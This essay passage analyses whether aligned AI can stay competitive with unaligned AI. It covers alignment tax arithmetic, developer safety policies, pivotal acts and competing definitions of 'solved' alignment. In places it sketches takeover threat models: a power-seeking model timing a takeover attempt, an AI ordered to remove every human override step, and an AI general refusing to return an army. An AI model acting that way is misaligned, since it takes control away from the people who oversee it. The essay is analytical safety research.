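An audience member suggested to Carlsmith a rule that would ban locusts and allow every other set of values. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a few kinds of values were dangerous, but said people would still need to consider the other ways the strategy-stealing assumption can fail. For example, an agent that is merely less cautious than its rivals might have an advantage.

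A narrow rule seems much safer than general control over technology, and a low alignment tax makes it easier to keep the rule narrow. If unaligned AI is only slightly better than aligned AI, few people will want to break the law, and light inspection may be enough. If it is vastly better, the authority has to watch nearly everyone who owns powerful computers. Making aligned AI more competitive therefore helps even people who plan to rely on enforcement.

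### Spending a lead

A developer that is ahead can slow down to do safety work without anyone else's agreement. Suppose it leads by *L* months and safety work reduces its speed by a fraction τ, while its closest rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after *L*/τ months. For a six-month lead, the results are as follows:

| Effort diverted to safety | Months until the rival catches up |
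|---|---|
| All of it (a complete pause) | 6 |
| Half | 12 |
| A fifth | 30 |
| A tenth | 60 |

The developer gets the same total safety work in every row, equal to six months at full effort. It can therefore stay ahead despite a one-off delay shorter than its lead, but not despite delays that recur indefinitely. The developer must also know roughly how far ahead it is. If it overestimates its lead, even a one-month delay can lose it the race, as in Greenblatt's example of two companies.

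Models whose weights anyone can download further limit what delay can achieve. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. The best of these models are Chinese and trail the strongest public models by some months. If a leading company withholds a dangerous ability for longer than that, it may only postpone the day when everyone has it. The company can use the intervening months to prepare defences, but keeping the ability out of circulation for years would require the developers of open models to hold back as well.

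### Defence by people who obey the law

A majority could also use force, which can in principle overcome any disadvantage in cost or speed. Steven Byrnes argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that force may help less than it seems, because aligned AI used by law-abiding people might not stop reckless users.

Suppose an aligned AI warns its owners that a foreign company is about to switch on an AI system the company can't control. The owners can publish the warning, alert the authorities and strengthen their own defences, but they can't legally break into the company's computers or destroy its equipment. An AI that does what its owners want won't do so either. If the authorities don't believe the warning, the owners may have no lawful way to stop the launch in time, even if their AI is the most capable in the world.

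The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a similar danger even if every AI obeys its owner. In its scenario, many people own AGIs that can rapidly improve themselves. Vicious owners might order theirs to attack first while better people hoped for peace, leading to disaster. The essay predicts that the first groups to control AGI will therefore probably attempt a "pivotal act", a drastic step to stop others from obtaining it, even if the attempt is risky.

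Planning a pivotal act could itself make the world more dangerous. A company that intended to sabotage its competitors would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Competitors who suspected the plan would have a strong reason to hurry or strike first.

The main reply is that attackers may not have such a large advantage. If defenders can survive a first strike, or detect preparations for one, the majority's greater resources will matter. Very capable AI advisers on every side might also recommend a deal, because a winner-takes-all contest would probably end in disaster. Some forecasters imagine American and Chinese AIs jointly designing a third AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries. Each government would need good evidence that the new AI had that purpose, so even this solution depends on the kind of assurance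 that makes aligned AI expensive.

Unaligned AI may also give some warning. Developers replace their models every few months, so a power-seeking model might have to attempt a takeover while its chances were still poor. A failed attempt could persuade governments to act against more dangerous systems. However, a system that waited for better odds would give no such warning, and neither would a person who used an obedient AI to do harm.

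### What developers promise

AI companies have had to decide what they will do if a rival takes fewer precautions. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, didn't depend on what rivals did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

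The version that took effect in July 2026 explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others didn't, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

Its remaining commitments to delay concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. They apply in two situations:

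- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

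Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless rival, which is where competition puts the most pressure on safety. The policy says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in that case, but Anthropic hasn't promised to. The second commitment could be useful if other developers made it too, because each would have a reason to show the others that it was being careful. According to the policy, Anthropic often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

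In a 2025 update to its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

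The clause has some logic, because a safeguard prevents less harm if criminals can get the same help from another company's AI. But the same logic lets the least careful developer weaken everyone else's precautions. If a rival's protection is at 3 on some scale and OpenAI's is at 8, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than its rival. The only real limit is then the requirement not to add meaningfully to overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

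### What developers do

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began to call for a general slowdown in AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Leaders of some of the other largest AI companies soon supported him (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

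*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a second essay published in November, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would give outside evaluators employee-like access to companies. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and slow overall progress at the frontier. Without waiting for a law, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and promised not to use a new frontier model to improve future AI for the first 14 days after training it.

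Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. That is four to six times as long as the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted on its own. The difference indicates how much more delay a company will accept if its rivals have to accept it too, but only roughly, since Anthropic calls its 14 days an experiment and a small first step.

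Critics think even the longer period is inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. The waiting periods would then total 12 weeks at 14 days per generation, or 12 to 18 months at 60 to 90 days. Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down.

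Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down only as much as the lead allows won't be enough. Lifland favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international agreement. If China were determined to race regardless, he would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing.

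Amodei also hopes that competition can make companies safer. He describes a "race to the top" in which job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. If this works, safety practices attract staff and customers, which offsets part of the burden of adopting them. Amodei offers only his own experience as evidence. The effect is most plausible for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can copy without giving up much, and it is much less likely to persuade a company to give up its lead.

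### What governments have agreed

The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, according to Amodei. Such evaluators could make it much easier to detect a company that skips safeguards. But advocating a step is weaker than requiring it, and evaluators deter a company only if the penalty for skipping safeguards outweighs what it gains by doing so.

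The White House has moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline would help each government learn about accidents, but it wouldn't restrict what either of them builds.

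## Whether "solved" should include competitiveness

Laws and treaties can keep expensive aligned AI in use, so the same alignment method might be enough in a well-governed world but useless in one where everyone races. People who disagree about whether solving alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment often disagree about how good a method must be to count as a solution.

### Three standards

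"Solved" could mean any of three things:

1. *Buildable*: developers can make an aligned AI at some price.
2. *Nearly free*: they can make one at no meaningful price, so it is about as fast, cheap and capable as the best unaligned AI.
3. *Evenly matched*: whatever an unaligned or less scrupulous actor does to gain influence, people with aligned AI and similar resources can do something that gains about as much.

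Each standard includes the ones above it. An evenly matched AI must also be nearly free, because if aligned AI did much less work for the same money, people using it couldn't match a rival with similar resources. But a nearly free AI might not be evenly matched, because its owners could still catch an engineered disease or be unable to make credible threats.

Zvi Mowshowitz uses the weakest standard. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, success means aligning AI "to a given user and developer", whether or not the result is competitive. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* likewise assumes only AGI that does what its owner intends. Both essays predict serious trouble even after alignment is solved, which is easier to understand given that their definition of success requires so little.

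In his comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Greenblatt assumes that developers can align individual systems without "any substantial additional costs".

Krueger took Greenblatt to mean that AI systems can be "trivially intent aligned", which sounds like the same standard. But Krueger's example of an owner who gambles on a successor doesn't fit it, because an owner who could trivially align the successor would not need to gamble. Krueger is imagining a world where today's system is easy to align, the next one isn't, and good evidence about either is hard to get. Greenblatt's assumption, read strictly, rules this out.

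Christiano wants aligned AI to be evenly matched with unaligned AI, which is the purpose of making it compatible with strategy-stealing. But his definition of alignment doesn't require competitiveness, so an AI that tries to help but is hopeless at it is still aligned.

### What Carlsmith requires

Carlsmith has gone into more detail than the others about what "solved" should mean. In his notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he divides any AI safety goal into six components. Three describe the AI: its capabilities, what it must not do, and what people can get it to do. The other three are competitiveness, verification (how confident people want to be that they have met the goal) and scaling (how confident they want to be that the same methods would work on more capable AI).

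For Carlsmith to count the problem as solved, the AI must be an agent vastly better than people at almost every intellectual task. It must not take part in a takeover, and people must be able to get enough useful work from it to gain many of the main benefits of such AI. Carlsmith does not strictly require verification or scaling, so a developer who made a safe AI by a lucky guess would have solved the problem. The definition therefore leaves out the burden of assuring that an AI is safe, which Krueger expects to be very large.

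Carlsmith requires the developer's methods to be competitive enough that nobody else causes an AI takeover by building a less safe system. He stresses that this requirement is "relative to a particular competitive landscape", so the methods don't have to beat every imaginable rival.

Carlsmith later revised part of the notes into an essay with a four-part definition:

- *Safety*: people avoid a "loss of control", in which AIs that seek power in ways no user or designer intended become the dominant actors on the planet.
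- *Benefits*: some people can get the main benefits of superintelligent AI if they choose to.
- *Creation*: someone has built superintelligent agents.
- *Elicitation*: people can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

People who stay safe without building superintelligent agents have "avoided" the problem. If they build the agents but can safely use them only for some tasks, such as mathematics, they have "handled" it. Carlsmith thinks both options should stay open, and that people should give up some benefits if safety requires it. He could therefore count a lasting worldwide ban on superintelligent agents as a success, even though it wouldn't solve the problem.

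Carlsmith considers and rejects a requirement he calls "fully competitive safety", under which careful developers would have to keep up with extremely incautious ones all the way to the most powerful AI possible. This would require an extremely low alignment tax. He asks instead for "adequately competitive safety", meaning a tax low enough to avoid loss of control given the rivals who actually exist. He doesn't list this as a separate condition because it follows from the requirement of safety.

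The requirement applies only until a developer succeeds, so on the essay's definition, one developer can solve alignment even when a loss of control is already imminent. An unsafe AI may have escaped, the developer may have too little power to stop its rivals, or its methods may be too slow for an ongoing race. The notes don't mention this possibility, and their wording seems to set a stricter requirement, that no rival ever causes a takeover.

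Carlsmith admits that it sounds strange to solve a problem and then fail at it later. He accepts this because he wants the definition to cover mainly technical work, and he writes that "aligning your superintelligence is one thing, doing stuff with it is another". He also hopes that whoever solves the problem will have safe, superintelligent help with the remaining work, such as dealing with reckless developers and checking whether the next generation of AI will be safe.

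Most of the gradual disempowerment story falls outside this definition. Carlsmith doesn't count it as a loss of control when people give power to AI voluntarily, without manipulation or coercion, although he says the result can still be bad. People could put AIs in charge of every company, court and army, and alignment would remain solved as long as the AIs did nothing their users or designers hadn't intended. He does warn that AIs with that much power would be harder to stop if they later went wrong. It is less clear what he would say about a board that hands over its company to avoid bankruptcy, since no AI has coerced the board but it had little real choice.

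Carlsmith doesn't claim that solving alignment in his sense would prevent such outcomes. In his talk on whether goodness can compete, he argues that good values might lose even if technical alignment were solved.

### Four test cases

The standards give different answers in four cases. In each one, the AI does what its owner wants.

| Case | Buildable | Nearly free | Evenly matched | Do people keep control? |
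|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI costs 30% more | Yes | No | No | Yes if rivals bear the cost too, or if the contest is short |
| It is free, but the owner won't deceive or threaten | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on who wins by doing so |
| It is free, and the owner orders whatever wins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most don't, and the owner may not |
| It is free, but recklessness pays | Yes | Yes | No | Careful people don't, but reckless ones may |

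An AI that costs 30% more does about 77% as much work for the same money. If only careful owners use it, they may lose business every year, but if the law makes every competitor use it, nobody loses ground and people can stay in charge indefinitely. In his notes, Carlsmith would still count an AI that ran 10% slower as giving access to the main benefits, and a 30% higher price probably wouldn't change that. This AI could count as a solution for him, but Greenblatt's argument wouldn't cover it.

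An aligned AI puts a scrupulous owner at almost no disadvantage only if we don't count the disadvantages that come from the owner's values. If the owner loses to a liar who also has an aligned AI, people remain in control, though less scrupulous ones. If the owner loses to an unaligned AI that lies, people lose control.

An owner who orders the AI to do whatever wins is in the position of Krueger's team A. The owner tells the AI to remove every step at which a person could overrule it, and the AI obeys. The owner can then no longer correct the AI's mistakes, and no one else has any say over what it does. The owner might still receive the profits, which is what matters most to Greenblatt, but only as long as the AI keeps trying to do what the owner wants.

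This AI meets all three standards, so even the strictest of them doesn't guarantee that people stay in control. The AI may also satisfy Carlsmith's definition, because the owner intended what happened. In his example, a dictator puts an AI general in charge of the army. The general hasn't gone rogue if it conquers a neighbour on the dictator's orders, but it has if it refuses to return the army when asked. By the same reasoning, a general ordered never to return the army wouldn't be going rogue by refusing.

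Recklessness is different because copying the rival's actions doesn't bring the same result, as in Wei Dai's button game. A cautious player could hand the decision to an AI that didn't mind ruin, but that AI would no longer share its owner's aims. If both sides did this, they might both be ruined.

### Having an option and using it

The strategy-stealing assumption is about strategies that people "can use", as Christiano puts it, whether or not they do. Humane people can therefore lose even when the evenly matched standard is met, by refusing strategies they would need to keep up.

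Suppose two freight brokers have equally good AIs. If both quote honest delivery times, or both lie, they split every hundred new orders equally. If only one lies, that broker wins 60. An honest owner whose rival lies gets 40 orders, and could get 50 by telling the AI to lie as well. Both firms have the same options, but the honest owner gives up ten orders in every hundred to avoid deceiving customers.

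The option still lets the owner decide how much honesty is worth to them, and perhaps make an exception in an emergency. But if the lost orders shrink the firm every year, the owner has less and less to decide about.

An unused option to threaten is less valuable than an unused option to lie. An owner with a reputation for honesty could start lying tomorrow, and the reputation would make the lies more convincing, but they would struggle to start making threats because nobody would expect them to follow through. The ability to threaten depends largely on being willing to carry out the threat, so a scrupulous owner may not have the option at all.

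The evenly matched standard also counts some safeguards as defects. If a developer trains its AI never to deceive people, even a ruthless owner can't use it to lie, and so lacks an option that an unscrupulous rival has. To meet the standard fully, the developer would have to sell an AI that lies well on request. Honest people would benefit from this ability only if they became willing to lie, while people who were already dishonest would use it at once.

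Someone who wants humane people to keep their influence might therefore also want them to be able to keep it without ruthless methods. A developer can't build this into an AI, because it depends on what competition rewards. Parts of a talk discussed in *When does competition lead to recognisable values* suggest that competition between advanced AIs might favour affection, friendship, play, curiosity and even democracy, though a commenter there doubts it. If the talk is right, scruples would be only a small disadvantage in the long run, but nobody has yet seen the kind of competition it describes.

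### Why include competitiveness

The simplest argument for including competitiveness is that a solution can't protect people if they don't use it. If aligned AI takes a thousand times as long to answer as unaligned AI, hardly anyone will use it. Announcing that alignment is solved could then make people less careful.

One reply is that good solutions can go unused for many reasons. If a drug cures a disease but patients can't afford it, most people would say that medicine has found a cure and that society has failed to distribute it. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes having access to a benefit from choosing to use it. Governments can also require an aligned AI that is expensive, but not one that nobody knows how to build.

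The reply works for moderate drawbacks but not for extreme ones. Carlsmith says that a thousandfold slowdown would be a very serious drawback, because people would lose many of the benefits that made them want the AI. His definition therefore limits how large these drawbacks can be, even in a world without rivals.

A second argument is that developers choose their methods under rivalry, so researchers who ignore this might spend years perfecting a method that no leading company would adopt. This is a strong reason to work on competitive methods, but that work doesn't require a new definition of "solved". Carlsmith says he discusses the competitiveness of alignment techniques for this reason, though he leaves full competitiveness out of what he means by "solved".

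Carlsmith also thinks rivals may become more careful. Nearly every developer has a reason to avoid losing control of its own AI, so better information about the danger, or free access to safety techniques, might persuade even a reckless one to take more care. The exception is a developer that wants only the most powerful system possible, whatever that system values. He suspects that this indifference would be hard to maintain. Once the developer's AI cared about anything, it would want its successor to care about the same thing, so it would have its own reason to be cautious. But that caution would protect the AI's aims, which might not include keeping people in charge.

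### Why leave it out

The main objection to including competitiveness is that it depends on rivals and laws as well as on the AI. If competitiveness were included, an engineer might finish a system and be unable to say whether it was aligned without knowing what companies in other countries were doing.

Many useful properties depend on circumstances, however. Whether a lock is secure depends on the burglars likely to try it, but a locksmith can still sensibly aim to make secure locks. Hubinger answers more directly in *Operationalizing Compatibility With Strategy-Stealing* by treating compatibility as a property of a single AI or training method, regardless of the situation in which people use it. An engineer could in principle test for it without knowing anything about rivals.

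Hubinger's answer succeeds only because it measures whether an AI is equally good at pursuing every goal, rather than whether it is competitive. An AI that was equally bad at pursuing every goal would pass his test, even though its owner would lose to almost anyone. Finding out whether people can keep up with their rivals eventually requires comparing their AI with what the rivals have.

It also follows that the same system could be a solution in one world and not in another. Suppose a treaty requires every country to use an aligned AI that costs 30% more. If one country withdraws, alignment stops being solved overnight, although nobody has changed the AI. Carlsmith accepts something like this when he ties competitiveness to the actual competitive landscape. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, he describes the challenge in a way that makes it less puzzling by separating two things:

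- The *problem profile* is the set of technical facts that make alignment easy or hard. One is how much competitiveness developers would lose by keeping an AI's reasoning in a form that people can read.
- The *competence profile* is the range of problem profiles that a civilisation could cope with.

When the country withdraws from the treaty, the alignment tax is still 30%, but the world can no longer bear one that high. If we treat these as separate facts, we can see what has gone wrong and who might fix it. Engineers could lower the tax, or diplomats could restore the treaty.

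Critics can also object that including competitiveness hides the coordination problem. If "solved" means that aligned AI can compete with unaligned AI in any contest, people may conclude that they don't need treaties or laws and blame engineers for failures that governments could have prevented. The claim that solving alignment protects human influence would also be partly true by definition, so people could learn little from it about what to expect from actual research.

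Leaving competitiveness out can hide the same problem, because many people will hear "alignment is solved" and assume the danger is over. Carlsmith guards against this by repeatedly saying that solving alignment in his sense isn't enough on its own, but people tend to repeat a short phrase without its qualifications.

On balance, the arguments for including competitiveness are better reasons to research how to make aligned AI competitive than to change what "solved" means. Even the strongest candidate condition, that aligned AI be evenly matched with unaligned AI, would not protect human oversight, since an evenly matched AI can still remove it when its owner tells it to. It seems clearer to call alignment solved when developers can build aligned AI, and to always state how much less competitive that AI is.

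### How small a "meaningful" cost is

The competitive disadvantage of alignment is hard to state because the same figure can be trivial or disastrous, depending on the situation. If a group with a large majority of resources lost 30% of them once, its share would barely change, but in a close race a one-off delay can mean losing outright.

A persistent slowdown matters more the longer growth lasts. Under the simple growth formula used earlier, people who start with 99% of resources would keep at least 90% while their rivals' resources grew 10,000-fold, provided alignment slowed their own growth by no more than about 26%. If the rivals' resources grew by a factor of 10²⁰, the limit would be about 5%. The 10% slowdown that Carlsmith's notes treat as compatible with the main benefits would therefore be harmless in the shorter contest but a serious handicap in the longer one.

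Carlsmith also distinguishes the tax on creating a safe AI from the tax on using one. The tax on use recurs because users bear it every time the AI works. Greenblatt and Krueger's dispute about whether the tax ever ends is mainly about the tax on creation.

The effect on a firm also depends on how much of its work AI does. If AI makes up 10% of its spending, an AI that costs 30% more raises its total costs by 3%, which loyal customers might not notice. If AI makes up 90%, total costs rise by 27%. A price difference that hardly matters while people do most of the work could therefore bankrupt careful firms once AI does nearly all of it.
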